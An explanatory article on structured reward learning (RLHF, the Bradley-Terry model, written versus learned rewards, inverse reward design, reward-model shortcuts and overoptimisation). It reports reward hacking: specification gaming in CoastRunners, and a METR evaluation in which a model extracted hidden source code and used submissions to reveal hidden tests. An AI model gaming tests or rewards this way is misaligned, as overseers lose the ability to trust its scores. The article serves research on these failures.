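# Structured reward learning: how much to build into a learned objective, and what cognitive science can supply

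## What a learned reward is and where structure can enter

Structured reward learning is a way of giving an AI system its objective. People supply data about what they want, for instance by choosing between two answers, and a learning method turns the data into a score for the system to raise. Before the learning starts, the designers decide what form the score can take, how people's choices relate to what they want, or both. This approach falls between two simpler ones, in which engineers either write the whole objective themselves or leave as much of it as possible to the data. Many of the assumptions designers can build in come from cognitive science, the study of how people think, value things and decide.

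In reinforcement learning, a system is trained by acting, receiving a number for what it did, and shifting towards whatever earned higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number to every outcome, action or response, and nothing else in the procedure marks one action as better than another. A quality that the rule omits can therefore disappear during training without lowering the reward.

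### Three ways to get a reward function

Engineers can sometimes write the reward function themselves. For an Atari game they can use the score, and for a simulated robot a formula over distances, positions and velocities often suffices. There is no obvious formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives these two examples and warns that a simple formula will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

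The second way is to learn the reward from people. If someone can demonstrate the task, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain their behaviour. If nobody can demonstrate it, people may still recognise it when they see it. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and its output served as the reward. With 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. People had to keep making comparisons during training. When the team used only comparisons from the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

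A third way is to learn the reward within a form that the designers have fixed. Riad Akrour and colleagues, whose approach Christiano's group built on, had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features, which were properties of an outcome that a programmer had coded by hand. People's comparisons were then used only to set the weights. Christiano's group dropped this assumption because their robots had dozens of moving parts to control and their games came with no ready-made features.

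### From comparisons to a trained language model

The best-known use of learned rewards today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people wrote. Second, they build a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human data. Annotators see a question with two answers and mark the better one. In the survey's running example, two models are asked who the South African president is, and the annotator prefers the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source over the one that says "Jacob Zuma". The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs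 a single number. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the original language model so that its answers score higher.

The third stage maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, typically the one from the first stage. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may drift into answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

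### The Bradley-Terry model and beta

A choice between two answers is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, the designers need a rule for how a person with given wants would choose. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. With a parameter for reliability added, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

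Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β (beta), the rationality parameter, measures how reliably choices follow the difference between them. If the rewards differ by 1 and β is 1, the person picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. With the same difference, the probability is 55% when β is 0.2 and over 99% when β is 5. When β is zero, it is exactly 50%, whatever the rewards.

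Fitting a reward model means searching for scores that make the observed choices likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

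Comparisons alone cannot determine a unique reward function, however many there are. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the data fix only the differences between scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that getting a unique reward function requires already knowing the reward of some reference action. The scale of the rewards is also undetermined, because beta enters the formula only as a multiplier of the reward difference. A difference of 5 at a beta of 0.2 gives the same 73% as a difference of 1 at a beta of 1. Developers of language models usually leave beta out, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the scores absorb the scale. That no longer works when reliability varies and the analyst wants to estimate it as well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*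 (2025) points out that reliability and reward can then be indistinguishable without a further assumption.

Beta also determines how strongly each answer counts as evidence. Suppose either A is better than B by 1 or B is better than A by 1. A single choice of A favours the first hypothesis by a factor of exp(β), which is 1.2 at a beta of 0.2, 2.7 at 1 and 148 at 5. If the designers set beta too high, a single careless click counts as near-proof. This fits the finding in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that overestimating beta is particularly harmful.

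### The two places for structure

Designers can build assumptions into the form of the reward function or into the human model, the assumed link between what a person wants and what they choose. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) defines the two separately. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and a second formula, which includes beta, converts rewards into choices.

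One place structure can enter is the form of the reward. A designer might choose its features by deciding that only an answer's accuracy and clarity matter. If the reward is additive, say twice the accuracy plus the clarity, then clarity adds as much to the reward for a false answer as for a true one. Monotonicity is a weaker constraint. It requires that more accuracy never lower the reward, but the shape of the curve can otherwise be fitted to the data. A rule can override all of these, for instance by giving zero reward to any answer that contains a private person's home address.

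The human model covers how often people err, what they notice, whether they care less about later events, and which alternatives they had in mind. Putting an assumption in the human model rather than the reward can affect how the trained system behaves. Suppose that annotators tend to pick the longer of two answers. One designer concludes that people value length and lets the reward rise with it, and the trained system becomes long-winded. Another concludes that hurried annotators mistake length for quality, and so puts a length term in the human model's choice rule instead of the reward. Both approaches fit the comparisons equally well, so choosing between them requires an assumption about people.

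Every method contains some of each kind of structure. Engineers who train on a hand-written reward and take it at face value assume that its author foresaw every situation the system would act in. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network with no hand-made features, but they still assumed that a clip's value is the sum of the rewards at each moment, with no discount for later ones, and that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that last assumption, the predicted probability that a person will choose one clip over the other can't exceed 95%, however much better it is.

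Liu and colleagues describe the final score of a language reward model as also being a weighted sum of features that the network has computed, from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. If those features stayed fixed, learning the reward would be ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. In practice developers train the whole network, but the starting features come from pretraining, and nobody chose or named them. The choice rule is still Bradley-Terry, which Lambert calls a useful approximation that often works well. Meta's Llama 2 team extended this rule with a margin for how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, but the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without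 a separate reward model, still has an implicit reward difference. This method also pools everyone's answers into one score.

Reward learning assumes that a single score can represent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. One of these, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his book that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences change over time, depend on framing and are sometimes circular.

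### Inductive bias, and a small example

A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses before it has seen any data. A prior is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities. A method needs some inductive bias, because without one it would have no grounds for predicting anything about a pair of answers it had not seen.

How strong the leaning should be depends on the amount of data. Suppose answers come in twenty lengths, from 50 words to 1,000 in steps of 50. People's true reward rises by 1 with each step up to 900 words, then falls by 1 with each of the last two. Annotators compare neighbouring lengths with a beta of 1, so they pick the better answer 73% of the time. A linear model has to learn only a weight on length, while a flexible model with a separate reward for each length must learn the direction of all nineteen steps.

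With ten comparisons, each on a different step, the flexible model has one unreliable answer for each of those steps and can only guess on the other nine. It gets 62% of the directions right on average, and a different ten answers would have given a quite different curve, an instability statisticians call variance. The linear model uses all ten answers together to decide whether longer is better or worse, and gets about 80% right on average.

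With ten thousand comparisons, the flexible model now does better than the linear one. Each step has more than five hundred answers, enough for the flexible model to get all nineteen directions right, including the late downturn. The linear model gets seventeen right, or 89%. More data won't correct the other two, because a straight line can't change direction. This remaining error is statistical bias, and the linear model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the truth.

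A designer might also assume that the reward rises to one peak and then falls, without specifying where the peak is. This form has few unknowns and can still fit the true reward, so it would do well with little data or a lot. It would fail if people liked both very short and very long answers and disliked those in between. Whether cognitive science can supply such assumptions is an empirical question. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, report one encouraging case. Psychological models predicted people's choices between gambles better than standard machine learning did when there were 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, but with about 10,000 pairs an unconstrained neural network predicted better. Ho and Griffiths treat a theory of choice as a constraint on the form of the predictor. Under expected utility theory, for instance, the appeal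 of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, so a network only has to learn the utility curve.

### Choices from a set

People reveal what they want in many ways besides picking one of two answers on a screen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found a common form for them. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen listed. The designer has to specify the set and also a grounding function, written ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do, since a reward function for robot behaviour cannot score a shove or a sentence directly. The probability of choosing option c is then

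P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in the set

With two options and no translation, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With three routes worth 2, 1 and 0, a person with a beta of 1 picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At a beta of 0.2, the shares are 40%, 33% and 27%. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that it follows if one assumes only that a person settles for a reward within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower beta.

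Their example is a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. The robot's reward has three weights, one each for staying off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal.

- In a comparison, the options are the two paths on display, and the choice rules out half of the possible weights. Both paths in the example end at the goal, so the choice carries no information about how much the goal matters.
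- In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown. One demonstration therefore rules out more, including every set of weights on which reaching the goal is bad.
- In a correction, the person pushes the robot as it moves. The options are all the pushes the person could have given, and the grounding function turns each into a smoothly bent version of the planned path.

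Switching the robot off fits too. The person could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that standing still from that moment on was better than what it was about to do.

Once every kind of feedback has a probability under each candidate reward, the designer can combine them by starting from a prior over reward functions and multiplying in the probability of each observed choice, provided that the choices are independent given the reward. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request early on, and comparisons were the most informative later, for fine-tuning. *MAVRL* (2026) scales up the same idea with neural networks, and combining several kinds of feedback improved both the recovered reward and the resulting behaviour. That feedback was synthetic, so the result doesn't show how well these probability models describe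 real people.

The weak spot is the set of options, which the designer usually has to guess. If a locked door forces someone to walk across the rug, but the designer's set includes the route around it, the robot will wrongly conclude that the rug does not matter.

Jeon and colleagues extend the frame to rewards that engineers write by hand. The engineer could have written many formulas and picked one that worked in the situations at hand, so the formula is evidence about what the engineer wanted, but weaker evidence for situations nobody tested. A robot that treats the formula this way stays uncertain in those situations instead of confidently applying it literally. The benefit depends on the robot's model of the human being roughly right. They warn that if the model is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have specified by hand.

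## The case for writing the objective down

Anyone who can read the code for a written reward function can see what earns points, work out which behaviour would earn the most, and object before training starts. Designers can change the function by editing a line, whereas changing a learned reward model means collecting new judgements and retraining. A written reward also isn't shaped by the habits of hurried annotators, so a long answer earns nothing for its length unless someone writes a term for it.

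Part of inspecting a written reward can be automated. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments in which the reward leads to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can then revise the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well the reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a stakeholder's, although the result is only as reliable as the preferences the stakeholder reports.

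### Answers a program can check

The case is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a short program can often check whether an answer is right. Developers call a reward computed this way a verifiable reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's version. For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek considered these checks resistant to manipulation and used them wherever it could. Creative writing has no known answer, so the company used a learned reward model for it. For such tasks, other developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria to check one by one.

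A month later DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with two written rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked parts. DeepSeek used no neural reward model, because its researchers had found that a model may learn to exploit one in large-scale training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the share of problems R1-Zero solved in a single attempt on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Majority voting over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to reason at greater length and recheck its steps, which nobody had programmed it to do.

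*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the finished model, R1, reached 79.8%, about level with OpenAI's o1 at 79.2% and about twice DeepSeek-V3's 39.2%. But R1-Zero is cleaner evidence for written rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1 also learned from curated examples of reasoning, and that its last stage added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

A rise in scores doesn't prove that the reward taught the model the skill. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites a finding that for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, random or even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones. Training probably drew out abilities those models already had. A reward for correct answers also needs a model that sometimes gets one, since otherwise every attempt scores the same. DeepSeek's results with smaller models are consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter model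 trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, while one of the same size trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6%.

Anything other than a final answer is also harder to check. DeepSeek tried to reward intermediate steps and gave up, partly because a step in general reasoning is hard to define and its correctness is hard to judge. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, finds that a plain accuracy reward leaves little room for exploitation but can fail in corner cases. ByteDance addressed this by using a language model as the checker, which covers more cases but makes the reward depend on learned judgement again.

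### Writing the form and fitting the numbers

In many tasks, designers know which events matter but not how many points each deserves. Programmatic reward design separates these two decisions. In Zhou and Li's version (*Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, 2021), an engineer writes the reward as a short program with blanks in place of the numbers, and an algorithm fills in the blanks from demonstrations.

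In one of their tasks, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program lists the events that earn or lose points, such as picking up the key, dropping it, unlocking the door and reaching the goal. If picking up the key earns 1 point, dropping it loses 0.5 and reaching the goal earns 10, the agent can gain 0.5 points each time it picks up the key and drops it. After 21 rounds, it has more points than it would get for reaching the goal. The engineer can close this loophole by requiring that dropping an unused key lose at least as many points as picking it up earns. The engineer can also require that no event earn more than reaching the goal. The algorithm then searches for point values under which the behaviour that the program rewards most is indistinguishable from an expert's.

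With ten demonstrations, agents learned the key task faster than with a reward for the goal alone, and a single demonstration worked just as well. Agents trained with two existing methods, which learned a neural-network reward from the demonstrations, scored close to zero. In a harder maze with locked and obstructed rooms, six demonstrations were enough, but performance dropped sharply with fewer. Zhou and Li also filled the blanks with random numbers that satisfied the constraints. In a task where the agent has to search several rooms for a key, the random numbers worked worse than rewarding only the goal, so the program's structure was not enough there without the fitted numbers.

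Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start earlier, with a task described in ordinary language. Their method has three steps, which they illustrate with driving.

1. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both come down to saving time, while "avoid tolls" comes down to saving money. Each basic objective then gets something measurable, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars.
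2. An algorithm removes measurements that would count the same thing twice. It uses a diagram of what causes what, in which a variable is redundant if the chosen variables already account for all its causes. If tolls and fuel alone determine the cost of a trip, a designer who measures both can leave out the cost. Among the sets of variables that cover everything, the algorithm picks the cheapest.
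3. The reward is a weighted sum of the remaining variables, and a person's choices between invented trips determine the weights.

The third step works like a guessing game. Suppose only time and money matter, and saving ten minutes is worth somewhere between $0 and $20 to the person. The first question is whether they would pay $10 for it. If they would, the next is whether they would pay $15. Each answer halves the range, so after five answers it is about 63 cents wide. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

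This efficiency depends on treating every answer as certain, which in the Bradley-Terry model would mean an infinite beta. Someone who values the ten minutes at $8 but carelessly agrees to pay $10 permanently rules out the right weight. Later questions cover only the remaining range, so no later answer can contradict the mistaken one. Shi and Knox present the absence of contradictions as a strength, but they report no experiments, and I expect the method to struggle with real people's answers.

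Language models can now do some of the writing. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model writes the whole reward function as Python code, aiming to train an agent that does well on a separate measure of the task. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) has two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what people might want from a task and turn the result into features for a weighted sum. People can still read and edit the code. None of these methods helps if every setting of the numbers is bad. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes fears that this is true for powerful AI.

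### How written rewards go wrong

The main objection to written rewards is specification gaming, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the standard example, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The agent drove in circles, collecting bonus points and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. The score was readable and contained no annotator errors, but the agent could earn a high score without winning.

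Experts make such mistakes even in tiny problems. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had found trial-and-error design in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process. Designers usually tinker because a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise gives a beginner agent little to learn from, so they add points for progress.

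Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The experts chose a reward and a learning algorithm, and 53% of them wrote a reward that was maximised by behaviour significantly different from what they intended. This happened because they graded each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

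A plausible set of grades, in a sensible order, can still favor the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step when it isn't hungry, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. Over 200 steps, an agent that walks between food and water, and is fed for 30% of the steps and hungry but not thirsty for another 25%, earns 60 + 25 = 85. An agent that stays at the water, never eats, and is free of thirst 90% of the time earns 90.

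In the same experiment, 68% of the experts also overfit their reward to their algorithm or its settings. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues compared thousands of rewards for the same task and found that their ranking under one setup was largely unrelated to their ranking under another. A reward that worked in testing may therefore stop working when an engineer changes the learning rate.

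Written checks are also vulnerable in much more capable systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

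| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. They come from scoring a test, not from training, so they don't show that the model learned to cheat from a faulty reward. But they do show that a system that can access the tests can pass them without doing the task, and a training reward based on the same tests would reward that. DeepSeek's claim of resistance to manipulation is more convincing for a boxed answer to a mathematics problem, where the model has no access to the checker, than for long software tasks.

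### The written reward as evidence

One reply keeps the written reward but stops taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted, an idea that Jeon and colleagues later absorbed into their general account of human feedback. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If w is the true reward and v the written one, then

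P(v given w) is proportional to exp(β × the average true reward, under w, of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment)

Here beta measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot normalises this probability over all the rewards the designer could have written, then multiplies it by its prior for w, following Bayes' rule.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. Suppose the training map has a dirt route and a grass route, and she can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along each route. She writes the one for dirt. With a beta of 1, she would do so 88% of the time if the dirt route were truly worth 2 more to her, and 12% of the time if the grass route were worth 2 more. Her choice therefore favours the hypothesis that the dirt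 route is worth more by a factor of 7.4.

The robot considers three hypotheses about the value of crossing a lava cell: −10, 0 and +10. Neither training route contains lava, so her choice is equally probable under all three. If the hypotheses were equally likely at the start, they still are. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the missing penalty and has no grounds for treating it as permission to cross.

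Now suppose the robot is given a map where the direct route is worth 5, not counting the one lava cell it crosses, and a detour is worth 4. A robot that takes the written reward literally chooses the direct route. A robot that averages over the three hypotheses does too, because the average value of lava is zero, so uncertainty alone doesn't change the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards. In that case the direct route is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so the robot takes the detour.

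In their simulated grid worlds, a robot using this approach reliably avoided lava when it had a feature for each terrain. The approach also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. It did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. Because the labels are not a linear function of the sensor readings, it was harder to find a weighted sum of those readings that produced the same behaviour as the written reward. The robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs candidate rewards that include one close to the true reward, and in these experiments every candidate was a weighted sum of features.

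Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since experts do write rewards that only roughly indicate what they want. But the results also cast doubt on the method's central assumption, that a written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment it was designed for. More than half of the experts wrote a reward that scored the wrong behaviour highest in that environment, and they did so because they shared a habit of grading situations one at a time. A low beta allows for random mistakes but not for a shared habit, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to future work. Inferring more about what a designer wants from the reward they wrote therefore requires a better model of the designer.

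Asking the designer more questions can also help. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the designer compare candidate reward functions, and the method chooses the comparisons that would be most informative. It substantially outperformed the original method in test environments, and it could infer a non-linear reward from questions about simple linear ones. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these rewards into a distribution over the true reward.

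### Written moral rewards alongside learned ones

Moral conduct is a hard case for both approaches. Few moral questions have answers that can be checked, but learning morality from preference data makes it difficult to see which values a system has learned. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes that developers write some moral values directly into the reward and have the system learn the rest from people. In a repeated game, for example, the written reward could penalise betraying a partner who has just cooperated, or it could equal the total that both players earn. Tennant and colleagues regard such rewards as transparent and cheap, but also as simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users. The learned part would add flexibility to a written foundation that anyone can inspect.

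The proposal comes from a position paper, and its success would depend on how developers combine the written and learned parts of the objective. If they add the scores, a large enough learned reward can outweigh a written prohibition, so the transparent written part no longer guarantees anything. If the written part always takes precedence, its omissions and loopholes also override the learned reward.

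## The case for learning the objective from data with few assumptions

People can often tell good work from bad without being able to say why. For example, someone who couldn't write a formula for clarity can still pick the clearer of two explanations. Advocates of learning the objective from data rely on this ability. They want designers to collect people's judgements and train a large neural network to learn the criteria behind them, deciding as little as possible in advance. Such a network is called an end-to-end reward model because it maps raw text or video to a score without hand-made features.

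Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave an early and full defence in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their plan, an agent learns what to achieve from people and how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. The plan rests on two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most humans learn each other's, and networks had already learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the difference between a cat and a dog in a picture. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves. No human expert would have recommended the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games, so nobody could have demonstrated it, but people could see that it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Leike and colleagues concede that the second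 assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They suggest asking for an explanation too, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

Choosing features by hand also limits what a reward model can learn from data. If a designer scores answers only on accuracy and clarity, the model can't learn that readers dislike being talked down to, however many comparisons it is trained on. A network that takes the whole answer as input can learn this, provided the annotators noticed the condescension.

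### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for general methods comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a method that uses more computation, through search or learning, overtakes it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges and cylinders, but now use networks that assume little beyond convolution and a few invariances.

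Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers design their systems as if the supply were fixed. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them. A psychological theory of what people value is the kind of knowledge he would leave out.

Sutton's examples support this conclusion less directly than they seem to. In chess and Go, programmers supplied the objective of winning, and the computer only had to work out how to achieve it. Speech and vision are closer precedents, because people had to label the examples those systems learned from. But human judgements don't get cheaper as fast as computing power does, so a method that needs ever more judgements doesn't benefit from the trend Sutton describes.

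Sutton himself has since criticised the use of human judgements as rewards. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object that raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, so an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather reward a cake recipe for how the cake tastes than for what an expert thinks of the recipe. They propose a neural network that computes the reward from the user's goal and signals from the world. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct the combination over time. A little human data could then direct a lot of learning from experience. The proposal is only a sketch, and people would still have to decide which signals to measure. Satisfaction is also a human judgement,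 and an agent could learn to please the user without making them fitter.

### From comparisons to a trained system

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. They could also call a pair equal or say that they couldn't compare it. The team trained several neural networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, then rescaled and averaged their scores to get the reward.

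People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. The team used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks. In some experiments, agents trained on human judgements outperformed agents trained on the task's real reward, possibly because people gave credit for progress that the real reward ignored. The team also tried asking people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but on some tasks this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

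For language models, the drift penalty on an answer is a constant c times the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become. An answer that is now 20 times likelier loses 3.0 × c from its reward. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / c), then rescales the probabilities so that they add to one. Training therefore magnifies mistakes in the reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the odds of that answer become 1.6 times what they should be when c is 1, and 148 times when c is 0.1.

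Reward models from 2025 and 2026 still follow the basic RLHF recipe. For example, in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), Li, Cheng and colleagues, a team mostly from Alibaba, fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. Other developers have changed parts of the recipe. According to Oprea and Bâra's review in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), some have a language model produce or explain the judgement itself, and others select the most informative comparisons to annotate.

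RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, so guessing would get 50%. The best version from Li and colleagues got 70.2% overall. It reached 95% on safety and 71% on chat, but only 62% on mathematics and 53% on code. Larger reward models may do better, but a reward model this inaccurate on code would be a poor substitute for running the code's tests.

### Shortcuts in place of quality

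The main objection to learning with few assumptions is that a network can predict people's choices from the wrong features. Good answers are often longer, more neatly formatted or more agreeable than bad ones. These properties are easier to detect than quality, so a reward model can learn to rely on them. Li and colleagues call these misleading patterns in the data "inductive biases", a term that usually refers to a learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others.

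Li and colleagues tested a standard reward model for each. On RM-Bench, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.533, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The training data doesn't obviously explain this, since its preferred answers were shorter on average. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the model scored answers wrongly, because some of the longer ones may have been better.

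The formatting test is more convincing because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves. They started with 71,600 comparisons and added false ones that labelled the same answer as better when it was in bold or formatted as a list. The bold examples made up 0.7% of the training pairs and the lists 1.4%. The standard model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Without the added pairs, it preferred bold answers 49.0% of the time and lists 52.5%, so false pairs making up about one-fiftieth of the training data were enough to create strong preferences.

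To study agreement, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the pairs, and in 70% of those pairs the answer with the phrase was the preferred one. The model trained on these pairs picked the better of two ordinary answers 86.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 79.7% when the researchers added the phrase to the worse answer.

Oprea and Bâra found that adding named properties of the answers can also help. They trained ten language models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. None reached 0.74 from the text alone, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best reached 0.84 when the researchers also supplied each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. This counts against the idea that a network will learn everything relevant from the text alone. But the test measured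 agreement with the annotators. If annotators mistake length for quality, a model given the length will predict their judgments better and may still be a worse reward.

### Overoptimisation

A small flaw in a reward model may hardly matter when the model only ranks ordinary answers, but it can matter more in training, which searches for answers that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. Overoptimisation begins when the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

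Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to measure this without paying for endless human judgements. They let a "gold" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled the comparisons, a second reward model, the proxy, learned from those labels, and a language model trained against the proxy. The researchers could then check the gold score at any point. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

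gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4, and by about 55 it has all gone.

Larger language models gained less from this training but overoptimised about as much. The popular drift penalty can stop a model from diverging too far, but in these experiments it raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

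Direct preference optimisation is also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the same formula fitted well.

These studies left open how much more training a larger set of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a simple answer. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as

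√(the smaller of log M and K)

Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of n draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows like √(log n). With a divergence of K, the system can be about as selective as if it were picking the best of exp(K) answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of those is the best answer one can identify from the data. The lower of these two limits applies, so the permitted divergence should grow with log M.

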